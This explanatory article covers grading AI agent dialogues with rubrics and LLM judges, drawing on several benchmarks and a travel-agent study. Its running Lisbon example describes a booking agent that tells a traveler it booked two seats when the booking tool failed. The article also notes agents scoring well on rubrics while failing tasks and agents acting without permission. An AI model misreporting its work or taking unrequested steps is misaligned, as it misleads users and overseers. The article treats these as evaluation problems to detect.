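# Grading agent dialogues with rubrics: choosing criteria such as planning, proactiveness and helpfulness, and checking LLM judges against human annotators

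## What does it mean to grade an agent's conversation against a rubric?

An agent dialogue is a multi-turn conversation in which an AI system works on a task for a user, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. The system may call tools, which are software functions that search for flights, look up an order or write a reservation to a database. There are usually far too many dialogues for people to read, so developers write down the qualities they care about and have a large language model (LLM) grade each dialogue on them.

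A rubric is a written document that lists criteria, each naming one quality. Under each criterion, level descriptions state what a dialogue must show to earn a given score. An LLM judge is a model that applies the rubric, and annotators are people who do the same. An item is whatever receives one score: a dialogue, a single turn, or one yes/no check. Developers use the scores to compare systems, to monitor them after release, and as a reward in training. Jiang, Ju and colleagues (2024) used them as a reward in *Towards Full Delegation*, with a travel-planning agent at Meta. An agent trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

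### A worked example

Suppose a traveler tells a booking agent that they want to fly to Lisbon in the second week of May and would rather not spend too much. The agent asks which city they are leaving from and on which dates. The traveler says they are leaving from Boston around the 11th, returning a week later, and bringing their elderly mother. The agent searches for flights on the 11th, offers two seats on a one-stop morning flight at $640 each, and asks whether the mother will need a wheelchair at the airport. The traveler says she will and accepts the flight. On the sixth turn, the agent says it has booked both seats and requested the wheelchair. But the log of tool calls shows that the booking tool returned an error, and no reservation exists.

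Here is a rubric with two criteria. Scores of 2 and 4 are for dialogues that fall in between.

| Score | Clarification: does the agent ask when the traveler is vague? | Proactiveness: does the agent raise useful matters that the traveler has not? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Asks about every vague statement that could change the booking | Raises a need that fits this particular traveler |
| 3 | Asks about some vague statements and guesses at others | Raises only generic matters that would suit any traveler |
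| 1 | Never asks, and guesses throughout | Raises nothing |

The layout is a shortened version of the one Jiang and colleagues gave their annotators, which spelled out all five levels. The judge receives the rubric and the dialogue together in one block of text:

```
Read the conversation between a booking agent and a traveler.
Score the agent from 1 to 5 on each criterion below.

(the two criteria and their level descriptions)
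(the six turns, with every tool call and its result)

Explain each score first, pointing to specific turns.
Return JSON with an "explanation" and a "score" per criterion.
```

And it returns something like this:

```
{"clarification": {
   "explanation": "Turn 2 asks for the city and dates. Turn 4 treats
    'the 11th or so' as the 11th, and the agent never asks for a budget.",
   "score": 3},
 "proactiveness": {
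   "explanation": "Turn 4 asks about a wheelchair, which the traveler
    had not mentioned and turns out to need.",
   "score": 5}}
```

It is normal for careful readers to disagree about scores like these. One might give 4 for clarification, reasoning that quoting a price and letting the traveler refuse it is a good way to learn what "too much" means.

Jiang and colleagues had the judge score all their criteria in one call. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark in which agents use web tools to answer an opening request and two follow-ups, instead used a separate call for each criterion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also recommends separate calls in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the dialogue does not contain enough information.

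### Scoring a turn or the whole dialogue

The judge above gave each criterion one score for the whole dialogue. If it had scored each agent turn separately, it would have missed some of the evidence. Turn 4 looks excellent on its own, but comparing it with the traveler's "or so" in turn 3 shows that the agent guessed.

Turn-level scoring works well when the turn contains everything relevant to the score. The judge in *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), which concerns a voice assistant, receives one question, the facts the assistant had available and the spoken answer, and rates that turn from 1 to 5 on three criteria. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, the judge reads the conversation history but scores only the last response, with a yes or no on one rubric item. The judge in *CoReflect* (2026) writes a short observation on each response, summarizes these as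 strengths and weaknesses of the conversation, and then gives one rating per criterion.

The choice of item to grade can change the score a great deal. In *ToolTurns*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues. That is higher than the roughly 34% (0.696³) expected if the three results were independent, so successes cluster somewhat within dialogues. The two measures rank the nine agents in almost the same order, though. Grading a dialogue in pieces can also produce wrong grades. The task-success judge in *ToolTurns* is given only the tool results for the current request, so it can mark an agent down for reusing something the agent correctly found earlier.

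Clarification and planning are hard to see in a single turn, which is a good reason to score them over the whole dialogue. In their survey *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that an agent can answer every question correctly and still fail the user by being confusing or inconsistent.

### Scoring the conversation or the outcome

The Lisbon agent received respectable scores of 3 and 5, but the traveler has no ticket. Although the judge could see the booking error, neither criterion covers task success, which is whether the agent fulfilled the user's request. Anthropic's guide also uses a flight to make this distinction. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

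Jiang and colleagues call these two things procedure evaluation and outcome evaluation, and argue that an agent needs both. The results in *ToolTurns* suggest that the two can differ widely. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rubric score of the nine agents but the second-lowest task success, 56.3%. On one problem it scored 0.925 out of 1 on the rubric while failing all three requests. The rubric rewarded economy and consistency with tool results, and GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any agent, so it could score well without answering the user. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.23, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Nine agents is a small sample for a correlation, and an LLM judge also decided task success, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

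An automatic outcome check can also misjudge a dialogue. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which a program compares the final database with the expected one. These participants judged 70.6% of the dialogues that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Such a pass/fail check cannot distinguish full completion from a correct refusal of something the airline's policy forbids. But users can be wrong too. The Lisbon traveler would report a success if asked before reaching the airport.

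### Giving a score or picking the better of two

A judge can also read two dialogues and name the better one. This is pairwise judging; scoring one dialogue at a time is pointwise.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* for comparing an agent's attempts in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. They train agents on open-ended work such as travel planning. As an agent improved, its attempts at the same request became more alike and their pointwise scores bunched together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same attempts repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as they did between different attempts. Comparing attempts directly produced a more usable ranking.

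Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a reason to score answers one at a time (pointwise) rather than compare them in pairs (pairwise). They rewrote the answer that a judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its substance. This flipped pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for pointwise scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, pointwise judges gave them the same score at least 84% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in under 8% of cases.

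These results are more consistent than they seem, because a pointwise scale tends to miss small differences. This helps when the difference is only in tone, but hurts when one plan is slightly better.

Pairwise comparison is even harder with long dialogues. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, used recorded conversations of 25 minutes or more, and two of these together are too long for many models to process. Two of their four judges also picked the first conversation around 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues deal with this order effect by running each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and adding the scores. The judges that Züfle and Tripathi tested were fairly small open models, so the biases may well be weaker in the best current ones. Whichever model is used, pairwise judging doesn't show whether the better dialogue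 is good.

### Real users or a user simulator

In most large evaluations, a user simulator plays the user, here the traveler. The simulator is a language model with written instructions about what the user wants. Gholami and colleagues used one to run 2,620 dialogues for each of nine agents, which would be very expensive with people.

Simulated users are easier for an agent to serve than real people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages far more often (29% of turns, against 1% for GPT-4o as the simulator), while simulators tended to supply the relevant details up front. This matters for a rubric like the one above, because if the traveler's first message gives exact dates, a budget and the mother's wheelchair, the agent has nothing left to clarify and little to be proactive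 about. Jiang and colleagues therefore told their simulated traveler to answer only the question at hand, and Gholami's simulator holds details back until the agent asks.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer, and the success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. When recruited people played the customer, agents succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator with only one way of talking would not reveal this gap. The people in both studies were playing a part from written instructions, so even these figures don't show how agents perform with customers who have their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues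 suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

### The two jobs of human annotators

Annotators help choose the rubric's criteria by scoring a sample of dialogues on every candidate criterion. The developers then compare the scores across criteria. If dialogues that score high on planning nearly always score high on prioritization, the two are probably not worth scoring separately. Jiang and colleagues reduced five criteria to three this way.

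Annotators also supply the reference scores that developers use to check the judge. Developers compare a person's score with the judge's on the same dialogue and criterion, and summarize the comparison with an agreement coefficient, a statistic that usually corrects for chance matches. Gholami and colleagues found closer agreement on task success than on their rubric's criteria.

Choosing criteria and checking the LLM judge are separate tasks. Even if annotators show that clarification and proactiveness are clearly distinct qualities, the judge might still score both inaccurately.

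Reference scores are also less useful for checking a judge when the annotators and the judge were given different tasks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes this problem with SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of news summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition and looking at five summaries side by side. Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but gave the judges different definitions or none, and scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When the judge's scores then differ from the annotators', it is hard to know whether the judge is at fault.

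### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest is noise, such as a judge giving the Lisbon dialogue a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. A score is valid if it measures the quality it is named after. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

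A judge might score proactiveness by counting the agent's questions, whatever its rubric says. Its scores would be reliable, because they would barely change from run to run and would reflect a real difference in how many questions agents ask. But they would not be a valid measure of proactiveness, because an agent that asks the Lisbon traveler about parking, pets and favorite airlines would outscore one that asks only about the wheelchair. Averaging over more runs would not fix this, and comparing the judge with annotators might not reveal it if the better agents in the sample also ask more questions.

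Changing the dialogue on purpose can expose it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific claims, testing judgments of whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some of their edits changed the correct answer and others did not, with human annotators deciding which were which. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. The numbers may differ for booking dialogues, but the same test is easy to run on the Lisbon example by replacing the wheelchair question in turn 4 with one about parking and checking whether the proactiveness score drops from 5.

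## What do planning, proactiveness and helpfulness mean once they have to be scored?

Replacing the wheelchair question with one about parking tests a judge only if everyone agrees that the wheelchair question was the proactive one. Rubric writers often disagree about this. The travel-agent study and two 2026 benchmarks define "planning" and "proactive" quite differently, so an agent that earns a 5 under one definition can fail under another.

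### Planning

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the agent's job is to find out what a traveler wants, almost entirely by asking questions. Planning there means the order of those questions. An annotator judges whether the agent's turns cover what matters and follow logically. The Lisbon agent would score well because it starts with the departure city and the dates, which every flight search requires. An agent that opened by asking about seat preferences would score lower, even if it went on to book the same flight.

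*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian et al., 2026) scores the finished plan instead. Each of its 307 tasks is a household problem, such as opening a tight pickle jar, and the agent answers with a list of steps. The agent isn't told in advance which tools the house lacks or which methods the user dislikes. When its plan conflicts with one of these hidden constraints, a simulated user points this out and the agent writes a new plan. The dialogue ends when a plan conflicts with none of the constraints, when the agent goes two turns without running into a new one, or after 20 turns. Three LLM judges rate every plan from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, and a plan passes if its average rating is at least 4 on each dimension.

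| Dimension | What the judges ask about the plan | Average score | Lowest to highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can someone carry it out without outside help? | 4.98 | 4.90–5.00 |
| Concreteness | Are the steps specific? | 4.77 | 4.36–5.00 |
| Step ordering | Do the steps come in a workable order? | 4.75 | 4.38–4.97 |
| Feasibility | Would an ordinary household have the tools? | 4.69 | 4.55–4.79 |
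| Safety | Would it avoid hurting anyone? | 4.56 | 4.41–4.83 |
| Physical plausibility | Would the tools have the claimed effect? | 4.08 | 3.48–4.69 |
| Consequence awareness | Does it deal with likely damage to the surroundings? | 3.88 | 3.18–4.78 |
| Effectiveness | Would it achieve the goal? | 3.72 | 2.96–4.57 |

Step ordering is the closest of the eight criteria to planning in the travel-agent sense, and all ten models do fairly well on it. They differ far more on effectiveness. For example, when asked to fix a table lamp with damaged wiring, GPT-5 proposed tying a plastic bag over the plug, writing a warning on the bag, and putting the lamp away in a closet. These steps are safe and sensibly ordered, but they leave the lamp broken, and the judges gave the plan 1.33 for effectiveness.

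Because of plans like this, satisfying the constraints was often not enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 91% of its dialogues with a plan that broke no constraint, but only 35% with one that also passed the rubric. Success rates also depend heavily on the pass mark. GPT-5 succeeded on 68% of tasks with a pass mark of 4. It would have succeeded on 85% with a mark of 3 and only 15% with a mark of 5, behind the smaller GPT-5-Mini at 21%.

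To check the LLM judges, eight PhD-level annotators scored the final plans of 240 dialogues, using the same definitions and examples as the judges. The annotator's score equaled the judges' average in at least 60% of cases on six of the eight dimensions, all except physical plausibility and effectiveness. Across all eight dimensions, more than 80% of scores differed by at most one point.

Only one annotator scored each dialogue, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. This makes the weaker results hard to interpret, because the judges may be bad at telling whether a plan would work, or people may disagree about it too. The stronger results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. Nearly every plan gets a 5 for autonomy, so a judge that always gave a 5 would look accurate. Physical plausibility and effectiveness, where the judges' scores matched the human scores less well,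 are among the three dimensions that separate the models most.

Liu and colleagues also found that the three judges agreed closely with one another, with an average standard deviation below 0.30 on every dimension. But they calculated this from each judge's score for a whole model, where disagreements about single plans can cancel out.

Planning is hardest to score in dialogues where something changes halfway. Suppose the Lisbon traveler mentions on the fifth turn that their mother has just had a hip operation. A good agent drops its list of questions and asks about aisle seats, flight length and whether a doctor has cleared her to fly. The travel-agent rubric gives its top score for prioritization to an agent that strictly follows its question plan and also asks the important questions first, but here the agent cannot do both. This conflict disappears when judges score only the latest plan,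 because the agent then loses no points for changing it.

### Proactiveness

In the travel-agent rubric, a proactive agent asks good questions about the traveler's preferences. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a proactive response as one that addresses a need the conversation implies but the user has not stated. The evidence is a link between a detail the user mentioned in passing, called an anchor, and something useful in the reply.

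This rules out much that people might call proactive. Doing what the user asked does not count, however well the model does it. Neither does asking about something the user has already mentioned, giving advice that would suit anyone, or closing with an offer of further help.

The benchmark tests three kinds of proactive reply, at different stages of a ten-turn conversation:

| Trigger type | Intended turns | What the reply must do | Example of a pass |
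|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 1–3 | Infer a need from one detail | The user mentions that a project coordinator is away, and the model warns that the schedule may slip |
| Critical | 4–7 | Combine two or more details into a new conclusion | The user has ripe tomatoes and a two-night trip coming up, and the model points out that the tomatoes won't keep |
| Recovery | 8–10 | Add something useful after the user says the task is done | The user plans to load the car after work, and the model lists the equipment to pack |

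A trigger is a turn at which the judge scores the assistant's reply. A separate model, called the Planner, chooses the triggers and writes a rubric for each one that defines a pass, a partial and a fail. It writes the rubric before the assistant answers, so nobody can adjust it to fit an impressive answer. The assistant never sees the rubric. A pass earns 1 point and a partial earns half a point, and the judge has to quote the words in the reply that justify its score.

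In the coordinator example, GPT-5.5 got only a partial score. Its response identified some unfinished coordination and suggested keeping a log of it, but otherwise gave the checklist the user had asked for. Qwen3.5-397B passed because its response also included advice to warn the client about the schedule.

Harfi and colleagues generated 198 dialogues containing 624 triggers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. They then had 16 models rewrite only the replies at the triggers, so that every model was tested on the same conversations and rubrics. However, a more proactive assistant might have led the conversation in a different direction. To test the effect of this limitation, they regenerated 20 of the dialogues with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. The ranking of 11 models stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

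Recovery triggers were by far the hardest. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 37.2% of them, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. On emergent triggers, the best model passed 72.9%. Recovery failures were classified for eight models, and almost all were either pleasantries or repetitions of finished work. Models that passed more emergent triggers generally passed more critical ones too, but the link with recovery results was much weaker. Kimi-K2.6 ranked sixth overall but thirteenth on recovery, a weakness that a single proactiveness score would hide.

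### When is a question proactive?

The two definitions conflict most sharply over questions. Applied to the Lisbon dialogue, they would treat some possible moves roughly like this:

| What the agent does | Travel-agent rubric | Implied-need definition |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the mother needs a wheelchair | Proactive | Proactive, because "elderly" hints at the need |
| Asks which airline the traveler prefers | Proactive, though a generic question scores lower | Not proactive, because nothing the traveler said prompts it |
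| Asks which day in the second week of May | Belongs under clarification | Not proactive, because the traveler has already brought up the dates |
| Suggests a longer layover so the mother need not rush | No credit, because it is not a question | Proactive |

Each definition suits the agent it was written for. The travel agent exists to learn people's preferences, so asking questions is its job. The assistants in *ProactBench* are meant to contribute something, and asking the user to repeat or refine a request only returns the work to the user. But the two scores should not share a name in the same report, because training an agent on the first would make it ask more questions, while training on the second would make it volunteer more advice.

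Some dialogues are hard to score under either definition. Suppose the traveler answers the wheelchair question by saying that their mother runs marathons and would be offended by it. The agent based the question on a real detail, so a judge that sees the conversation only up to the agent's reply would pass it. An annotator who reads the whole dialogue might well mark it down.

### Checking ProactBench against people and other judges

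Harfi and colleagues had crowd workers score 60 of the triggers using the same rubrics as the judge. They split the sample evenly across trigger types and models, and almost evenly across the judge's pass, partial and fail scores. Agreement among the 17 raters they kept was 0.69 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for any number of raters.

On the 45 triggers with at least three ratings, the raters' majority verdict matched that of the judge, GPT-5.4, on 29 and was one step apart on another 13. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes a pass–fail disagreement more than a pass–partial one, was 0.59. With so few triggers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.34 to 0.79. Agreement with the judge was highest on recovery (0.79) and lowest on emergent triggers (0.40).

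People were more lenient than the judge in 11 of the 16 disagreements. In all three outright reversals, they passed a reply that the judge had failed. The 11-to-5 split could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with people giving some credit for ordinary helpfulness, which the definition excludes.

Harfi and colleagues dropped one rater, not counted among the 17, for disagreeing with the judge. They had decided in advance to exclude anyone whose weighted kappa with the judge fell below 0.10 over at least five triggers. Fixing a rule beforehand prevents convenient exclusions later, but this rule is circular because the study was meant to find out whether people agree with the judge. The rule also can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who has a different idea of proactiveness.

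Excluding the rater seems to have had little effect here. Weighted kappa between individual ratings and the judge's was 0.50 without that rater and 0.48 with them. The paper gives no such comparison for the alpha of 0.69 or the majority-vote kappa of 0.59. A rule that excluded raters based on how quickly they answer, or on how well they agree with one another, would avoid the problem.

The judge may also be biased. GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and scored the replies, and GPT-5.5, from the same developer, came first. To check this, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-K2.6 rescore seven models on 50 of the dialogues. GPT-5.5's lead on recovery shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 with Claude as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi. The runner-up, Qwen3.5-397B, scored about 27 with both GPT-5.4 and Claude, so nearly all of the change in the lead between those two judges came from GPT-5.5, which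 fell from 52.9 to 35.7. This drop would be expected if GPT-5.4 gives higher scores to replies written in its own family's style.

GPT-5.5 still came first on recovery with every judge, but Qwen3.5-397B overtook it across all trigger types combined with both new judges. The new judges used the rubrics GPT-5.4 had written, so the test would not detect bias in the rubrics.

None of this shows that users want what the rubric rewards. In a second study, Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubric for each recovery trigger and had it write a new reply. Eight raters compared the old and new replies side by side. They chose the new reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that were not ties, and in 70% of those where the judge had already passed the old reply.

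That is a strong preference, but it is less clear what the raters preferred. Each rater picked the response that was "more helpful and proactive", so someone who found a reply proactive but annoying had no way to say so. The rubric also specified what the model should look for in each conversation, and the study covered only one model and one type of trigger.

### Unwanted initiative

Neither definition of proactiveness penalizes unwanted help. Harfi and colleagues acknowledge this gap, saying that models should learn when initiative is welcome and that norms about unsolicited advice differ between cultures.

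*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's initiative as demanding effort from the user. The user has to read unrequested suggestions and correct poor work, and interruptions break their concentration. Together, these burdens can outweigh the benefit. The paper distinguishes three depths of intervention: an agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or act without asking.

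The Lisbon agent suggested a wheelchair. If it had requested one without asking first, the outcome would have been the same, since the mother needed it. Many travelers would still object to an agent that did this.

Oh and colleagues found some support for this in a study that took 30 participants through written scenarios. Trust fell sharply after the agent intervened just once at a depth the user did not want, even when the work was correct, and did not always recover once the agent returned to the behavior the user preferred. Participants also often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent worked during their downtime, even if the result needed corrections.

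An LLM judge may miss whether an agent intervened at the right depth. Oh and colleagues ran 23 combinations of model and agent software through simulated scenarios lasting several days, and had an LLM judge score the user's trust. The trust scores mostly followed how well the agent had done the work, and changed relatively little when the agent intervened at the wrong depth. But doing good work correlated only weakly with choosing the right depth (0.34), so a judge that infers one from the other will often be wrong.

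Developers can write the downsides of proactiveness into the level descriptions. For a booking agent, the lowest level could cover taking a hard-to-undo step without permission, such as paying for travel insurance. The top level could require suggestions that fit this traveler and are easy to decline. An agent should also be able to score well by leaving the traveler alone when nothing needs raising. Otherwise, the agent that makes the most suggestions will usually score highest.

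### Clarification

To score clarification, an annotator has to find each vague statement by the user and see what the agent did next. Annotators disagree even about which statements are vague. Some will think "around the 11th" needs a follow-up question, while others will think offering a flight on the 11th is a good response.

A dialogue with no vague statements is even harder to score. In the travel-agent rubric, an agent that always asks when the traveler is vague gets a 5, and one that never asks gets a 1, however clear the traveler is. If the traveler gives exact dates, a budget and an airport in the first message, an agent that asks for no clarification fits both descriptions. This probably came up often in that study, because the dialogues people annotated were synthetic and the prompt used to generate them called for a traveler who was "detailed and clear". A "not applicable" option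 would have helped with such dialogues.

A higher clarification score also doesn't guarantee that the agent learned more. The small Llama model that Jiang and colleagues started from averaged 15.5 rounds of conversation and scored 3.90 on clarification. After a first stage of fine-tuning, it averaged 9.4 rounds and scored 3.68, but its accuracy on the preferences that mattered most to each traveler rose from 0.30 to 0.42. The fine-tuned agent was better at choosing what to ask, which the clarification criterion does not measure.

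Agents can also learn things without asking questions. In *AdaPlanBench*, an agent learns what the user dislikes by proposing a plan and hearing the objection. Models that uncovered more constraints per turn also succeeded more often, with correlations of about 0.9 across the ten models. Liu and colleagues call this proactive exploration, which gives "proactive" another meaning. Part of the correlation comes from the rules, because a dialogue ends early and counts as a failure if the agent stops uncovering constraints.

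The Lisbon agent's $640 offer tested the traveler's budget in the same way. One such offer is efficient, but a traveler who has to reject five would probably rather have been asked for a budget. The rubric should state whether an offer counts as clarification and, if so, how many the agent can make before they stop counting.

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the broadest of these criteria because almost anything an agent does well also helps the user. An annotator who has just given a 5 for the wheelchair question will count it again when scoring helpfulness. That overlap is one reason Jiang and colleagues dropped the criterion.

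A narrower definition can reduce the overlap, but the choice of definition can reverse the score. Suppose a traveler wants a refund for a nonrefundable ticket. The agent looks up the booking, explains the airline's rule clearly and declines. The agent deserves a 5 if helpfulness means giving information, but something closer to a 1 if it means making progress toward what the traveler asked for. If helpfulness means a general impression, the score will depend on whether the annotator sympathizes more with the traveler or the airline.

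The travel-agent rubric combines two of these meanings. Its question is whether the agent is generally helpful, which calls for an overall impression, but its levels describe how accurate, relevant and complete the agent's information is. The agent in that study mostly collects information and gives very little. Taken literally, the lowest level would apply to an agent that interviewed the traveler excellently but told them nothing. Annotators who went by the question would have scored such an agent quite differently from those who went by the levels.

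Raters who go by general impression also favor a pleasant tone. In one dialogue that Harfi and colleagues reproduce, the user says they have finished preparing a snack kit for a day out. GPT-5.5 congratulates them, restates the plan and tells them to get some sleep. The judge failed this reply on recovery because it added nothing new, but an annotator who was asked only whether the assistant was helpful might easily give it a 4 or 5.

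Scoring progress on the task avoids that, and is close to what Liu and colleagues call effectiveness. The lamp in the closet would get a low score however careful the instructions were. But a developer who already scores task success would then count nearly the same thing twice.

For a booking agent with a separate task-success score, the information definition is the most useful of the three. It measures whether the prices, rules and confirmations the agent gave were true and complete, which the other criteria do not cover. The Lisbon agent would score badly because it told the traveler it had booked two seats when it had booked none.

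## Which criteria should be kept, merged or dropped?

Two criteria with different definitions can still produce nearly the same scores. Scoring both wastes annotators' time, and if the rubric adds its scores together, one quality counts twice. The travel-agent study checked its annotators' scores for this overlap.

### From five criteria to three

In a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, Jiang and colleagues set four aims for an agent that people could trust with a whole task: accuracy, proactivity, efficiency and credibility. They could easily calculate accuracy by comparing the agent's final summary with each simulated traveler's list of true preferences. Proactivity and credibility were too abstract to calculate this way, so they proposed five criteria for an LLM judge to score: planning, prioritization, proactiveness, clarification and helpfulness.

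To test the five criteria, they had 58 people in the United States score 200 dialogues written by Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Three people scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 on every criterion and gave a reason for each score. Most annotators scored 10 to 15 dialogues. The table shows how the criteria correlated.

| | Planning | Prioritization | Proactiveness | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
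| Prioritization | 0.71 | | | |
| Proactiveness | 0.45 | 0.53 | | |
| Clarification | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.58 | |
| Helpfulness | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Jiang and colleagues reduced their criteria to three. They merged planning and prioritization because the two had a correlation of 0.71, and dropped helpfulness because it correlated with all the others, "likely due to its subjective and non-concrete nature".

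Merging two criteria means writing a new one. Annotators assessed planning by whether the agent's initial question plan was "reasonable and the order logically correct", and prioritization by whether the agent would "follow the question plan and prioritize more important questions". The LLM judge's merged criterion was whether the agent would "ask questions in a logically correct order and prioritize more important questions".

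The level descriptions changed too. For a 5 on planning, the annotators' rubric required a plan that was "comprehensive, covering all necessary aspects". The judge's rubric omits this requirement and reuses the old prioritization levels, with "reasonable" added before "question plan". An agent that asks four sensible questions in a good order but forgets to ask about the budget would have lost planning points with the annotators, yet it could get full marks from the judge. Nobody had tested the merged criterion with human annotators before the judge began using it.

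### What the trained agent gained

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to be a travel agent. It first learned to imitate the synthetic dialogues. After that it went through several rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model produces two dialogues for the same traveler and learns to favor the one with the higher reward. The reward was

R = αR_c + (1 − α)R_a

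where R_c is accuracy, R_a is the sum of the judge's three scores, and α was 0.1 in the main experiment. The judge's scores therefore had nine times the weight of accuracy. When the team tried values of α from 0 to 0.3, higher values generally gave more accurate agents with somewhat lower rubric scores.

These are the main results for 1,000 simulated travelers that were not used in the agent's training. "Critical" preferences are the 20% that mattered most to each traveler.

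| Agent | Rounds of conversation | Accuracy, all preferences | Accuracy, critical preferences | Planning and prioritization | Proactiveness | Clarification | Judge's total (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 15.5 | 0.231 | 0.301 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 3.90 | 11.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 15.5 | 0.243 | 0.308 | 3.95 | 4.19 | 3.84 | 12.00 |
| 8B after imitation | 9.4 | 0.261 | 0.417 | 4.46 | 4.25 | 3.68 | 12.41 |
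| 8B after DPO round 2 | 9.8 | 0.279 | 0.425 | 4.48 | 4.32 | 4.13 | 12.95 |
| 8B after DPO round 3 | 11.2 | 0.295 | 0.442 | 4.35 | 4.30 | 3.99 | 12.67 |

Merging or splitting criteria changes how much each quality counts toward the total score. The best total rose from 11.86 to 12.95, and more than half of that gain came from the criterion that merged planning and prioritization. If the two had stayed separate and each had improved as much, that improvement would have counted twice and the total would have risen further.

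The round 2 agent scored higher on the rubric but was less accurate than the round 3 agent, a version trained on the dialogues of both rounds, and a version that used a different reference model in each round. Across these four agents, rubric totals ran in exactly the opposite order to accuracy, from 12.95 for the least accurate to 12.10 for the most accurate, so a developer who looked only at the rubric would have picked the least accurate one. Longer conversations probably explain much of this, since the most accurate version talked for 15.4 rounds and had more chances to ask about preferences.

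### What the study leaves out

Jiang and colleagues used the annotators' scores to choose the criteria, then had the LLM judge do the scoring. They don't report how well the judge's scores matched the human ones. They also don't report how often the annotators agreed, in either the main text or the appendices, though this would have been easy to calculate with three annotators for every dialogue.

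Llama 3.1 405B wrote the dialogues the agent learned to imitate, scored dialogues for the training reward, and judged the final test. If this model is biased toward a certain style of conversation, the agent learned that style by imitation, was rewarded for it in training, and scored higher for it in the test. The rise from 11.86 to 12.95 shows that training raised the judge's scores, but it is much weaker evidence that a person would prefer the new agent.

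The accuracy results are better evidence because they depend on the traveler's true preferences rather than the judge's opinion, but they are still noisy. In 13 of the 20 low-accuracy dialogues the team examined, the simulated traveler or the model that wrote the summary caused the problem, not the agent.

### Why two criteria correlate

A correlation of 0.71 between two criteria is a good reason to examine them more closely, but it doesn't show that they measure the same thing. The correlation has at least three possible explanations, each plausible in this study.

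The criteria may really be redundant. The annotators' prioritization question depended on the plan they had just scored under planning. An agent with no discernible plan would get a 1 on both, whatever it did next, so some of the 0.71 came from the wording of the question.

The planning and prioritization scores may also have a shared cause. The prompt for the synthetic dialogues told Llama to have the agent work through the traveler's most important preferences in a given order, so how well Llama followed that instruction would raise or lower both scores together. A different agent might plan its questions well but then spend six turns on a minor preference such as hotel pools, which would separate the two criteria. All 200 dialogues came from one model, so the annotators may have seen few cases like that.

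The last possibility is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences scores that should be separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea to 1920 work on human ratings, and has its judges score one criterion at a time to avoid the effect. An annotator who was impressed by the wheelchair question in the Lisbon dialogue might also give the agent a 5 for planning, without thinking much about the order of the questions. The travel-agent annotators each scored all five criteria for a dialogue, so an overall impression could have influenced every score.

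SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, provides good evidence that this happens. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the crowd workers rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them. A team that had used only the crowd workers' scores might well have merged all four criteria.

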